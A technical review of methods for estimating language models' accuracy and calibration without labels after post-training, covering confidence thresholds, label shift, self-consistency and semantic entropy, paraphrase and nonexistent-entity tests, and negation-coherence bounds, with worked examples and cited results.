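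### Borrowing from older labels

Other estimators start from older answers that someone has graded, which lets them correct for known overconfidence. The difference-of-confidences method takes the accuracy on the graded answers and adds the change in average confidence since then. It works for a miscalibrated model as long as the gap between confidence and accuracy stays the same. Suppose a model had 60% accuracy and an average confidence of 0.62 before post-training, and its average confidence then rose to 0.90. The method would estimate an accuracy of 88%, even if accuracy were still 60% and the model had only become more overconfident.

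Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, use a threshold instead. If 60% of the graded answers were correct, they find the confidence level that 60% of all the graded answers exceed, say 0.8. The estimated accuracy on new data is the fraction of answers with confidence above 0.8. This estimate is accurate if the new data has as many wrong answers above the threshold as right answers below it, because the two errors then cancel.

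Thresholding often works well when the model stays fixed and the data change. On naturally shifted versions of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, its average error in estimating accuracy was 0.8 percentage points, compared with 6.0 for average confidence. Both figures are for models that Garg and colleagues had first recalibrated on older data. On images of subtypes that were absent from training, such as unfamiliar breeds of a known animal, the average error was between 7 and 18 points. Post-training is a harder case because it changes the confidences directly. If it pushes every confidence above the 0.8 threshold, the estimated accuracy becomes 100%.

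More elaborate estimators have the same dependence. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) fits a separate confidence correction for each class and reports 43% lower estimation error than earlier methods on real-world classification tasks. The method fits the corrections on labelled images and relies on them carrying over to new ones, such as those from another hospital's scanner. *Leveraging Gradients for Unsupervised Accuracy Estimation under Distribution Shift* (Xie, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) measures how strongly one training step on the new inputs would adjust the network's last layer. That step needs labels, so the method uses the model's own prediction where confidence is high and a random label elsewhere. This assumes that mistakes occur mostly at low confidence, but Huang and colleagues found that post-training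 multiplied the mistakes at high confidence.

### Why no estimator works in every case

Every estimator needs an assumption, however clever its design. Garg and colleagues prove this even for someone who knows exactly how inputs and correct labels were distributed in the old setting and how inputs are distributed in the new one, which is far more than a real developer knows. With no restrictions on the classifier or on how the relation between inputs and labels may have changed, this person can determine the accuracy of every classifier only if the available information leaves a single possibility for the new relation.

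The proof is by construction. Suppose the possible labels are 0 and 1, and two relations, P and Q, fit everything known but differ on some inputs. A classifier can then answer 0 wherever label 1 is more likely under P than under Q, and 1 wherever label 1 is less likely under P. This classifier makes more errors if P is true than if Q is true, and the available data cannot show which is true. Knowing the true relation would also be enough to build the best possible classifier, so estimating accuracy in general is as hard as solving the original task.

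The theorem allows good estimates in particular cases. P and Q might imply the same accuracy for a given model, or knowing how developers trained the model might rule out one of them. The small errors on ImageNet are therefore consistent with the theorem.

The theorem covers a fixed model on changed data, but we can apply the same reasoning to post-training by treating each question and answer together as the input and the answer's correctness as the label. Post-training does not change whether a given answer to a given question is correct, but the old grades do not cover the retrained model's new answers. If the input is only the model's confidence, the old grades probably cover the retrained model's confidence values, but post-training can change how often answers given with 0.9 confidence are correct.

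### If only the class frequencies change

One way to make the problem solvable is to assume label shift, which means that the frequency of each class changes but examples within a class look the same as before. During a flu outbreak, for instance, more patients have flu, but the symptoms of flu stay the same.

We can apply this to a language model by treating right and wrong answers as the two classes. Suppose that someone graded 1,000 answers before post-training. Of 500 right answers, 350 had high confidence, and of 500 wrong answers, 50 did. After post-training, 580 of 1,000 ungraded answers have high confidence. Under label shift, 70% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones still have high confidence, so the new share of right answers, $r$, satisfies

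$$0.7r + 0.1(1-r) = 0.58$$

which gives $r = 0.8$. The assumption also gives the accuracy of the high-confidence answers, which is 0.7 × 0.8 / 0.58, or about 97%. Other assumptions fit the same 580 answers equally well:

| What post-training left unchanged | Accuracy | Accuracy of high-confidence answers |
|---|---|---|
| How often right answers, and wrong answers, have high confidence | 80% | 97% |
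| Accuracy at each confidence level | 61% | 88% |
| Overall accuracy, and how often right answers have high confidence | 50% | 60% |

In the last row, post-training has taught the model nothing and raised the share of wrong answers with high confidence from 10% to 46%. Someone who assumed label shift would conclude that the model had improved greatly. Garg and colleagues give a similar example, in which the same data imply one error rate under label shift and another if the relation between inputs and labels is unchanged.

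In *LaSCal*, Popordanoska, Radevski and colleagues estimate a model's calibration error under label shift, where class frequencies change but the distribution of inputs within each class does not. They compare old labelled data with new unlabelled outputs to estimate how class frequencies have changed, then reweight the old data to match. With enough data, the estimate approaches the true calibration error, provided that the model is fixed and label shift holds. Their tests on images and product reviews ensured that label shift held, because they created the shift by changing how many examples came from each class. *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (2022) relaxes the assumption by letting a few input features change along with the class frequencies. Neither method covers a change in the model itself.

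### Replacing correctness with a proxy

Many methods for language models replace correctness with a proxy, something observable that tends to go with it. Let $Z$ be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, let $C$ be the reported confidence, and let $S$ be the proxy, such as self-consistency. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, which trains confidence to match self-consistency, gives this inequality:

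$$\bigl|E[Z \mid C] - C\bigr| \;\le\; \bigl|E[S \mid C] - C\bigr| + \bigl|E[Z - S \mid C]\bigr|$$

Here $E[Z \mid C]$ is the accuracy of answers with confidence $C$, so the left side is the calibration gap at that confidence. The inequality follows from adding and subtracting $E[S \mid C]$ on the left. Unlabelled data are enough to measure the gap between confidence and proxy on the right, and recalibration can shrink it. Measuring the gap between proxy and correctness requires labels, so a method without them has to assume this gap is small.

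Training can widen the gap between proxy and correctness without any visible sign. Take again the questions for which answer A is right 60% of the time and answer B 40%. A model that gives A with probability 0.6 has a confidence, a self-consistency and an accuracy of 0.6 whenever it answers A, and 0.4 whenever it answers B. Every term in the inequality is zero. After reinforcement learning the model always answers A, so its confidence and self-consistency are both 1 while its accuracy is 0.6:

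$$|0.6 - 1| \;\le\; |1 - 1| + |0.6 - 1|$$

The calibration gap has grown from 0 to 0.4, but confidence still matches self-consistency exactly. A check that compares confidence with self-consistency therefore detects no problem before or after training.

The check can also raise a false alarm. If answers with confidence 0.9 have an average self-consistency of 0.7 and an accuracy of 0.9, confidence and self-consistency differ by 0.2 even though the confidence is perfectly calibrated.

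A mismatch between average confidence and average self-consistency over the same answers proves, without any assumption, that at least one of them differs from accuracy. If they are 0.9 and 0.6, at least one must be off by 0.15 or more, but the outputs alone aren't enough to tell which.

The gap between self-consistency and correctness varies by task. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* tests self-consistency over 100 samples directly as the confidence score, so nearly all the calibration error comes from that gap. Expected calibration error (ECE) averaged 0.037 on mathematics and 0.144 on science and general-knowledge questions, which makes self-consistency a much safer proxy for correctness in mathematics. All the models had already been post-trained, so these figures do not show how much of the gap post-training caused.

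### What each family of methods assumes

Each family of label-free methods relies on its own substitute for labels, and post-training can undermine each substitute in a different way.

| Family of methods | What it assumes in place of labels | How post-training can break the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence and CBPE | Confidence is calibrated on the new answers | Confidence rises faster than accuracy |
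| Difference of confidences | The gap between confidence and accuracy is the same as on older graded answers | The gap widens |
| Thresholds from older labels | Wrong answers above the threshold are as numerous as right answers below it | Wrong answers move above the threshold |
| Label-shift calibration | Right answers and wrong answers each keep their old spread of confidence | Wrong answers become more confident |
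| Repeated sampling | Answers that the model repeats more often are more likely to be correct | The model repeats the same wrong answer |
| Altered questions | A model that knows the answer responds consistently to every version | The model is consistently wrong |
| Agreement between models | Models rarely make the same mistake, or disagree about as often as they err | Similar training gives the models the same mistakes |
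| Verifier model | The verifier can spot errors that the first model misses | Both models find the same wrong answers convincing |
| Comparison with the base model | The base model's confidence is calibrated on the answers being judged | The post-trained model writes answers that the base model cannot judge |
| Probes on activations | The probe reads whether a statement is true, not some related property | Activations change so that the probe no longer tracks truth |

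## Asking the same question repeatedly

A model that is guessing will often give a different answer each time, so repeating a question can reveal uncertainty that a single answer doesn't show. Repeated-sampling methods turn this variation into a confidence score. They work only if the answers a model repeats most often are also the most likely to be right.

### One question, ten samples

Suppose we ask a model ten times for the capital of Saskatchewan, with some randomness in its choice of tokens. It writes "Regina" four times, "The capital is Regina" twice, "Saskatoon" twice, "It's Saskatoon" once and "Winnipeg" once.

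The next step is to group the answers by meaning. For numbers or multiple-choice letters, exact matching is enough. For free text, *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) follows the common rule that two answers are equivalent if a separate language model judges that each implies the other. In this example, grouping gives six answers for Regina, three for Saskatoon and one for Winnipeg.

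Regina's self-consistency, its share of the samples, is 0.6. Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced in 2023, summarises the whole split. In its simplest form, with $p_g$ as the share of samples in group $g$, it is

$$H = -\sum_g p_g \ln p_g$$

For our ten samples, the entropy is 0.90. It would be zero if every sample had the same meaning and 2.30 if all ten had different meanings. Counting the five wordings as different answers would have raised it to 1.47, and the model would have looked less certain only because it varied its phrasing.

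Unlike self-consistency, entropy depends on how the samples that don't give the most common answer are divided. If six of ten samples agree, self-consistency is 0.6. Entropy is 0.67 if the other four also agree with one another, and 1.23 if those four all differ. But self-consistency lies between 0 and 1 and can be used directly as a confidence, while entropy only ranks answers until someone converts it to a probability.

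Both scores also depend on the sampling temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks tokens. At a temperature of zero, the model always picks its most likely token, so its repeated answers look perfectly consistent. Comparing a model before and after training therefore requires using the same temperature for both.

Even a few samples give some information about whether a model is wrong. In *When Models Hesitate*, Arana, Carandang and colleagues (2026) took five samples for each of 130 prompts and used the entropy of the answers to predict errors. The AUROC was 0.64 for GPT-4o, 0.75 for Claude Haiku 4.5, 0.79 for GPT-4o mini and 0.80 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-4o made few mistakes, so its AUROC is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.51 to 0.77.

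The results by task were 0.68 on school mathematics, 0.66 on multiple-choice questions and 0.96 on instructions such as writing a sentence without digits. The 0.96 is not really label-free, because on that task a program recorded only whether each response followed the instruction, which is the same as checking whether it was correct.

### Two answers per question, pooled over many questions

Ten samples give a rough estimate. If a model's true rate of answering "Regina" is 0.6, ten samples will contain four to eight instances of that answer about 90% of the time. A hundred samples would give a much more precise estimate, but answering every question a hundred times is impractical for most deployed systems.

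Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026), in *Unsupervised Confidence Calibration for Reasoning LLMs from a Single Generation*, avoid most of this cost by pooling over questions. (The current version of the paper, which supplies the figures here, has the title *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*.) In its simplest form, the method has four steps:

1. The model answers each of a few hundred unlabelled questions, and its token probabilities give a first confidence score.
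2. The model answers each question once more, and a program records whether the two final answers agree.
3. A procedure called isotonic regression fits a rule that converts confidence into an agreement rate and never decreases as confidence rises.
4. For a new question, the model answers once, and the system reports the agreement rate for that level of confidence.

Suppose 50 questions have a token confidence of 0.80, 50 have 0.90 and 50 have 0.95, and the two answers agree on 20, 35 and 30 of them. The agreement rates are 0.4, 0.7 and 0.6. Because the rate falls between the last two groups, isotonic regression merges them into one group with a rate of 0.65. A new answer with a token confidence of 0.95 would get a reported confidence of 0.65.

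Two samples give little information about a model's self-consistency on one question, because they either agree or they don't. But if the model gives its first answer at a rate $s$, an independent second sample matches it with probability $s$. The agreement rate over a group of questions therefore estimates the group's average self-consistency without a separate estimate for each question.

Zollo and colleagues prove that the remaining calibration error, measured against self-consistency, shrinks towards zero as the number of questions grows. Their upper bound on this error shrinks slowly. Ignoring a logarithmic factor, halving the bound takes 64 times as many questions, though they acknowledge that it is not tight at the sample sizes they used. The proof does not address the gap between self-consistency and correctness.

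They tested the method on nine reasoning models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, from the Qwen3, Nemotron and DeepSeek families. All nine answered two sets of mathematics problems. Six also answered three sets of science and general-knowledge questions, which the other three could not answer in the required format. That makes 36 combinations of model and task, each with 1,000 questions. They used 40% of each set of 1,000 for calibration and 60% for testing.

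| Confidence score | Correct answers used | Samples per new question | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | No | 1 | 0.197 | 0.655 |
| Token probabilities, recalibrated by agreement | No | 1 | 0.069 | 0.647 |
| Learned score, recalibrated by agreement | No | 1 | 0.083 | 0.685 |
| Self-consistency | No | 100 | 0.090 | 0.836 |
| Supervised recalibration | Yes | 1 | 0.051 | 0.732 |

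Rescaling the token probabilities using agreement between pairs of answers removed about two thirds of their calibration error, nearly as much as using labels did. Like other forms of rescaling, it did not improve discrimination, the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones. The learned score improves discrimination somewhat by first training a small model to predict agreement from the reasoning model's activations. Both methods still discriminate far less well than drawing 100 samples.

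The recalibrated token probabilities have a lower ECE than self-consistency, even though they are fitted to it. One likely explanation is that overconfidence and underconfidence partly cancel in a coarser score. Suppose half the questions have a self-consistency of 1 and an accuracy of 0.8, and the other half have a self-consistency of 0.4 and an accuracy of 0.5. Self-consistency then has an ECE of 0.15. A score that gives every question 0.7, the average self-consistency, has an ECE of only 0.05, since overall accuracy is 0.65.

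Recalibration can also make calibration worse when the new questions differ from those it was fitted on. When Zollo and colleagues fitted it on one set of mathematics problems and tested it on the other, recalibrated token probabilities had an average ECE of 0.140, compared with 0.101 for the raw ones. Recalibration still helped when transferred between the question-answering sets, reducing ECE from 0.290 to 0.180. The learned score had a lower ECE in both cases, at 0.095 and 0.157.

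Based on these results, a large gap between token confidence and agreement is a useful warning sign for developers looking for training damage. In these models, the gap mostly meant that the token probabilities were too high. However, some mistakes stay the same from one sample to the next, and the gap doesn't reveal those.

### Errors that stay the same

If all ten samples had named Saskatoon, self-consistency would have been 1 and semantic entropy 0, but the answer would still have been wrong. Qwen3-8B made this mistake in one of Huang and colleagues' examples, giving "Saskatoon" a confidence of 0.987.

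Tan and colleagues call such mistakes self-consistent errors. The model answers once at a temperature of zero and 15 times at 0.5, and all 16 answers must have the same wrong meaning. The team counted these errors on science and trivia questions in Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters and Llama 3 models with 1 to 70 billion. As the models grew, errors that varied between samples became much rarer, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly, so they made up a growing share of all errors.

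They then tested semantic entropy on four models, comparing correct answers with each kind of error separately. The AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92 for errors that varied and between 0.36 and 0.54 for self-consistent ones. The low figures are close to inevitable, because the test selects errors that do not vary and then looks for them by measuring variation. If every selected error has zero entropy, and a fraction $f$ of the correct answers do too, then

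$$\text{AUROC} = \tfrac{1}{2}f$$

This cannot exceed 0.5. It falls below 0.5 whenever some correct answers vary, because those answers look less certain than the errors. The few results slightly above 0.5 are possible because the entropy came from a fresh set of ten samples, in which some of the errors could vary.

Token probabilities also did worse on self-consistent errors, with an AUROC of 0.46 to 0.63, compared with 0.65 to 0.86 on other errors. This result is more informative because Tan and colleagues did not use token probabilities to select the errors. It suggests that token probabilities help only a little in detecting the errors that sampling misses.

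The more important finding is how common these errors are, because that determines how well sampling works overall. AUROC is an average over pairs of right and wrong answers. If a share $w$ of the errors is self-consistent, and the correct answers are the same in both comparisons, then

$$\text{AUROC} = w \times \text{AUROC}_{\text{repeated}} + (1-w) \times \text{AUROC}_{\text{varying}}$$

For Qwen2.5-14B on trivia questions, Tan and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.44 for repeated errors and 0.91 for varying ones. A model with those two values that made 100 repeated errors and 300 varying ones would have an overall AUROC of 0.79. If a better version still made the 100 repeated errors but only 100 varying ones, the overall AUROC would drop to 0.67. Sampling would be worse at finding the remaining mistakes even though the model had become more accurate.

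Post-training could have the same effect by turning varying errors into repeated ones. Tan and colleagues tested only instruction-tuned models, so they cannot show whether it does. They suggest that the causes may include common misconceptions in the training data or biases from supervised training.

### Resampling confident errors after post-training

Huang and colleagues took 1,000 confident errors from the post-trained versions of Mistral-7B and Qwen3-8B and sampled ten new answers to each question at a temperature of 0.7. The same wrong answer recurred in 68.4% of cases for Mistral-7B and 72.3% for Qwen3-8B. The correct answer appeared only about 7% of the time for Mistral-7B and 6% for Qwen3-8B.

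The paper describes 68.4% as the rate for "aligned models", although it comes from Mistral-7B alone. It also sometimes treats these recurrence rates as a share of errors and sometimes as a share of samples, so they give only a rough idea of how stable the errors are. Huang and colleagues report no such rates for the base models, so the experiment shows that errors recur in post-trained models but not how much more often than in base models.

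Making the sampling more random did not help much. At a temperature of 1.0, recurrence in Mistral-7B fell to 44%, but the AUROC of self-consistency rose only from 0.535 to 0.548. The extra variation evidently affected right answers almost as much as wrong ones.

One simple rule is to sample five answers and abstain if fewer than 60% agree. In tests, it removed 6.3% of the confident errors in Mistral-7B, 5.2% in LLaMA-3.1-8B, 4.6% in Tülu 3 after DPO and 1.5% in Qwen3-8B. A control run without the rule removed between 0.5% and 3.7%, so the rule contributed very little, but it kept at least 98.6% of the confident correct answers.

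Huang and colleagues found that the AUROC of semantic entropy fell from 0.78 in base models to 0.51 after instruction tuning. They do not state which questions these two figures cover, and their detailed results do not include the 0.78. The 0.51 probably describes confident answers, because it is close to the self-consistency AUROCs for Mistral-7B (0.535) and Qwen3-8B (0.516), which come from 500 right and 500 wrong answers per model, all with a confidence of at least 0.95.

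The base-model figure is unlikely to come from a comparable set, since the base versions of both models made fewer than 100 confident errors each. If the 0.78 covers all questions and the 0.51 covers only confident answers, part of the fall comes from the change in questions. Few answers with very high token confidence vary when the model is sampled again, however the model was trained. We therefore can't use the fall to measure how much post-training damaged the ranking of answers in general.

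The self-consistency results for Qwen3-8B also contradict each other. They include a false-positive rate of zero at a true-positive rate of 95%, which is possible only if the AUROC is at least 0.95, but the reported AUROC is 0.516. The abstention rule's poor performance suggests that the low AUROC is correct, but it would be wise to recompute both the AUROC and the false-positive rate.

Another experiment gives some evidence that training itself matters. On confident answers, self-consistency had an AUROC of 0.535 in Mistral-7B before extra preference training, 0.508 after ordinary DPO, and 0.658 after training that capped the gap between preferred and rejected responses. This fits the idea that letting the gap keep widening makes errors harder to find by sampling. But the three versions may not be confident about the same questions, so the differences in AUROC may again reflect different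 test questions as well as changes in the model.

### Why sampling worked better on reasoning models

Zollo and colleagues appear to have found the opposite, with self-consistency averaging an AUROC of 0.836 across post-trained reasoning models. Like Huang and colleagues, they tested Qwen3-8B and used questions from TriviaQA. Their average AUROC for self-consistency on TriviaQA was 0.894 across five Qwen3 models, while Huang and colleagues report 0.516 for Qwen3-8B on confident answers from TriviaQA and PopQA.

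Much of the difference probably comes from which answers each study includes. Zollo and colleagues scored all answers, including many low-confidence mistakes that sampling detects easily. A detector can do well on that mixture and still be useless for detecting the errors that remain after a system filters out every answer below 0.95.

The prompts also differed. Zollo and colleagues asked the models to reason step by step, while Huang and colleagues asked for only a name. A model can go wrong in a different way each time it reasons through a question, so its errors may vary more than when it answers directly. Neither study tested this explanation by changing only the prompt.

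Post-training doesn't seem to make sampling useless in general. The 0.894 on TriviaQA is close to the 0.886 that Wang and colleagues measured on *Jeopardy!* questions for Marin 8B, a model still in pretraining. But the models, prompts and questions differ too much for this comparison to rule out damage. A proper test would compare a base model with its post-trained version on the same complete set of questions, at the same temperature, and report how many errors of each kind they make.

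How well self-consistency works also depends on the type of question. For the Qwen3 models, its AUROC ranged from 0.903 on multilingual mathematics to 0.718 on WebQuestions, a set of general-knowledge questions. A developer who tests it on mathematics, where answers are easy to grade, could overestimate how well it works elsewhere.

### Trained confidence that follows consistency

Combining sampling with a second signal, such as a confidence estimator trained on graded answers, might help catch repeated errors. When both indicate that an answer is right, their agreement is more convincing than either alone only if the estimator has learned something other than how consistently the model answers.

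Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition when trained to predict their own accuracy*, tested what such estimators learn. They fine-tuned ten open models to predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, how much probability they would give to the correct option. The questions covered science, medicine and arithmetic, with different topics for training and testing. Training raised the correlation between the models' stated confidence and this probability from 0.04 to 0.73.

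They then compared the trained confidence with output consistency, which measures how concentrated a model's probabilities are on one option, right or wrong. For a question with $M$ options and an answer distribution with entropy $H$, it is

$$\text{consistency} = 1 - \frac{H}{\ln M}$$

Suppose a model gives 97% probability to a wrong option and 1% to each of the other three. Its accuracy on the question is 0.01, but its consistency is 0.88. A confidence estimator will therefore report high confidence if it tracks consistency, but should report almost none if it tracks accuracy.

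On medical questions, Qwen3.5-9B's trained confidence correlated at 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. Its confidence was far too high on many questions that it reliably got wrong. On arithmetic, the correlations were 0.84 with consistency and 0.99 with accuracy. Across the ten models, confidence followed consistency more closely than accuracy on the science and medicine tests, but followed accuracy more closely on the arithmetic tests.

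Yax and colleagues attribute the difference to how close the test questions are to the training questions. Their arithmetic categories resemble one another, while the held-out topics in science and medicine are much less like the training topics. Tests across subjects support this explanation: models trained on arithmetic switched to following consistency on science and medicine, and models trained on science or medicine followed consistency even on arithmetic. The further a question was from the training data, the more the models shifted towards consistency, but the correlation was 0.49, so distance explains only part of the shift.

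The models learned to follow consistency early in training and to follow accuracy later. This makes sense if a model can detect its own consistency on any question but has to learn from graded examples which topics it tends to get wrong. Those lessons would apply only to similar topics.

On unfamiliar questions, agreement between trained confidence and self-consistency proves little, because both will be high when the model is right but can also be high when it repeats a mistake. The trained score can still be useful there, since it had a correlation of 0.81 with accuracy on medical questions, but sampling could supply most of the same information without labels.

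The experiment covers only multiple-choice questions that the models answered without written reasoning. The models were small and ran at reduced numerical precision. It is not yet known whether larger reasoning models learn to recognise their repeated errors on new topics.

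## Changing the question and checking the confidence

Changing a question can sometimes reveal a mistake that the model makes every time, which repeating the question can't do. We need to know how the change should affect the model's confidence, but we don't need to know the answer to the original question. A paraphrase has the same answer as the original, so confidence should stay the same. A question about something that doesn't exist has no right answer, so confidence in any answer should be low. A claim and its negation can't both be likely, so the model shouldn't be confident in both.

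### Paraphrases and irrelevant text

Rewording a question, adding an irrelevant remark, or shuffling multiple-choice options should not change a model's confidence. To compare confidence before and after shuffling, we need to match options by their text, not their letter.

One way to use this is to spread a fixed number of samples over several wordings. In *Mapping from Meaning*, Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025) drew 12 answers to each question, either all from one wording or two from each of six paraphrases, and used the variation in meaning among the answers to predict errors. Their models included the 7B base version of Llama 2 and its RLHF-trained chat version.

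| Questions | Model | AUROC, one wording | AUROC, six wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Base | 0.875 | 0.881 |
| TriviaQA | Chat | 0.792 | 0.836 |
| Natural Questions | Base | 0.778 | 0.779 |
| Natural Questions | Chat | 0.681 | 0.731 |

Paraphrasing barely helped the base model, but it closed about half the gap between the chat and base models on both sets of questions. Part of the chat model's apparent loss of discrimination therefore came from its dependence on the exact wording.

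Cox and colleagues also measured how much of the variation in answers came from differences between wordings, which requires no labels. With two wordings and six samples of each, the share on Natural Questions was 25.5% for the base model and 32.1% for the chat model. Sampling noise alone would produce a share of about 16.7% even if a model ignored wording. A rise in this share after training could be a useful warning sign, but it would also occur if training only made the answers to each wording less varied. The evidence comes from a single pair of models released in 2023.

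More recent designs use more variants. *Inv-Entropy* (2025) uses nine paraphrases per question, and *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) combines 30 paraphrases with four versions of the instructions.

Confidence scores can pass these tests and still be badly calibrated. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) tested ten confidence estimators on 11 models, using ten wordings of the instructions. Its robustness score is 1 minus the average standard deviation of confidence across wordings that produced the same answer, so a model that always states 95% would score a perfect 1. On PopQA, stated confidence had a robustness of 0.98 and an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.61.

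Xia and colleagues therefore added a test of whether confidence changes when the answer's meaning changes. Most estimators did poorly on it, and stated confidence on PopQA scored only 0.07. A low score is suspicious, though two different answers can deserve the same confidence.

### Questions with no right answer

If someone invents a mineral and asks a model for its melting point, any temperature the model gives is wrong. On such questions, the model's average confidence in the details it makes up therefore equals its average overconfidence. *PhantomBench* (2026) recommends using nonexistent concepts for this reason, and reports that models behave similarly on rare real concepts, which often lack answer keys.

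The test can detect damage from training. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) compares models before and after training on confident documents about things that do not exist. The test pairs 24 invented entities with real ones of the same type, such as rivers or companies, and asks whether each is real. The score for an entity $e$ uses the probabilities of the two possible answers:

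$$p(e) = \frac{P(\text{real})}{P(\text{real}) + P(\text{fictional})}$$

In the original model, real entities scored 0.938 higher on average than invented ones. Fine-tuning on a separate set of documents for each false fact cut this gap to 0.620. Nearly all of the change came from the invented entities, whose average score rose from almost zero to about a third, while the scores of real entities stayed between 0.946 and 0.963. A second set of pairs, using well-known fictional entities, showed little change, so a developer who tested only those would have missed the damage.

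That training was meant to implant false beliefs, so it is weak evidence of how often ordinary post-training does the same. Released models vary widely in how often they accept nonexistent entities as real. In *HalluLens* (2025), Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct did so 2.28% of the time, the lowest rate in the test, while Llama 3.3 70B did so more often than the earlier Llama 3.1 70B.

When models invent something, they often sound sure of it. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) gave models coding requests that no program could satisfy or that named nonexistent software, and classed 66% of the resulting hallucinations as confident fabrications. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) asked models from four families how confident they were, and found higher confidence on fabrications than on correct factual answers. The AUROC was 0.28 to 0.36, so a filter that kept the most confident answers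 would have favoured the fabrications.

A tester can also take a real question that comes with a document and delete the evidence for the answer from the document. The model's confidence should then fall, unless it learned the answer in pretraining. Questions about invented things avoid this problem, but a model could learn to recognise them as a type. It might then reject every made-up mineral and remain overconfident about real ones.

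### A claim and its negation

Suppose we ask a model for the probability that a claim is true and, in a separate conversation, for the probability that it is false. We do this for many claims, and the model answers 0.9 every time.

Let $r$ be the unknown fraction of claims that are true. The calibration error is $|0.9 - r|$ for the first form of the question and $|0.9 - (1-r)|$ for the second. Since $|a| + |b|$ is never smaller than $|a+b|$, the average of the two errors satisfies

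$$\tfrac{1}{2}\Bigl(|0.9 - r| + |0.9 - (1-r)|\Bigr) \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,|0.9 + 0.9 - 1| = 0.4$$

The unknown $r$ cancels, so the average calibration error across the two forms is at least 0.4. If half the claims are true, both forms are off by 0.4. If 90% are true, the first form is perfectly calibrated and the second is off by 0.8. We therefore can't tell from the bound which form to distrust, and a developer who uses only the first form can't conclude that the confidence stated for that form is wrong.

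A betting argument gives the same number. If each probability is the price of a bet that pays 1 when the statement is true, someone who sells the model both bets collects 1.8 and pays out exactly 1, for a guaranteed profit of 0.4 per bet. A theorem by Bruno de Finetti, which *Revealed Rationality* (2026) applies to language models, extends this to any finite set of related questions. The probabilities are coherent, meaning that a single probability distribution could have produced them all, if and only if no combination of bets guarantees a profit.

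We can improve incoherent answers without knowing the truth. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.9 to both a claim and its negation. Exactly one of them is true, so the squared errors are 0.01 and 0.81, and their average, the Brier score, is 0.41. Replacing both answers with 0.5 lowers the score to 0.25, whether or not the claim is true.

### When incoherence proves miscalibration

An incoherent model can still be perfectly calibrated. Kato (2026), in *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence*, gives an example. Half of a set of claims are true, and a model gives the true ones a probability of 1 and the false ones 0. Asked about the negations, it always answers 0.5. Its answers for a claim and its negation therefore add up to 1.5 or 0.5 instead of 1. Yet it is perfectly calibrated on the claims, because it gets them all right, and on the negations,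 because half of them are true.

Calibration requires coherence only on average. If $\bar p$ is the average probability for the claims and $\bar n$ the average for their negations, the provable calibration error is at least

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,|\bar p + \bar n - 1|$$

In the counterexample, both averages are 0.5, so this bound is zero. Counting the pairs that don't add up to 1, or averaging how far each pair's sum is from 1, can therefore overstate what a test has proved about calibration.

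The difference matters with real models. *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) used 480 pairs of statements and their negations, such as "this label applies to this text" and "this label does not apply to this text", to test Jev, a commercial model that answers with probabilities instead of text, and two kinds of confidence from Qwen3.8-27B. The last column below applies the bound to the paper's published averages, ignoring sampling error.

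| Source of confidence | Average distance of the sum from 1 | Average sum | Smallest possible average calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.064 | 1.054 | 0.027 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, token probabilities | 0.293 | 0.736 | 0.132 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, stated probabilities | 0.122 | 1.054 | 0.027 |

The stated probabilities for a statement and its negation should sum to 1. Qwen's sums miss 1 by almost twice as much as Jev's, but the averages give the same minimum error for both because many of Qwen's misses cancel. Qwen's token probabilities fail in a consistent direction, favouring "no" for both the statement and its negation in 196 of the 480 pairs.

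The same model gives too little total probability by one measure and slightly too much by the other. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that such a violation shows only that the model's beliefs are incoherent, that the chosen confidence measure misrepresents them, or both. In any of these cases, the measured confidence is unreliable for a developer who plans to act on it.

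Besides using averages, Kato looks for patterns among unlabelled answers with similar confidence, which can reveal calibration error that averages miss. The method also allows for sampling error. Two text-classification datasets and four predictors gave eight combinations, of which seven qualified for the full test. All seven gave positive lower bounds on calibration error, from 0.029 to 0.194. These bounds were about half to nine tenths as large as estimates made with labels.

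Comparing two such bounds is riskier. On news articles, the bound was 0.185 for Qwen3.5-4B and 0.095 for Eikos-4B, a model built from it and trained to give probabilities. The extra training may have improved calibration, but a smaller lower bound can also mean that the test misses more of the error. For the same reason, a rise in the bound after post-training proves damage only if the new bound exceeds the model's actual calibration error before post-training, and measuring that error requires labels.

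### Tests on forecasts

Forecasting suits these checks because nobody can know the answers yet. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, tested GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 on questions about future events. Each check has its own violation score from 0 to 1, and they counted scores above 0.2 as strong violations.

| Check | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
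| An event and its negation add up to 1 | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Paraphrases get the same probability | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Quantities that can only rise or fall do so | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Conditional probabilities obey Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

These models are now old. GPT-4 improved greatly on the simple checks but little on Bayes' rule, which relates the probability of A given B to that of B given A. Prompting GPT-4 to consider each question alongside its negation cut strong violations of the negation check to 2.9%, but paraphrase violations rose to 17.3%, so a model can get better at one check without becoming more coherent in general.

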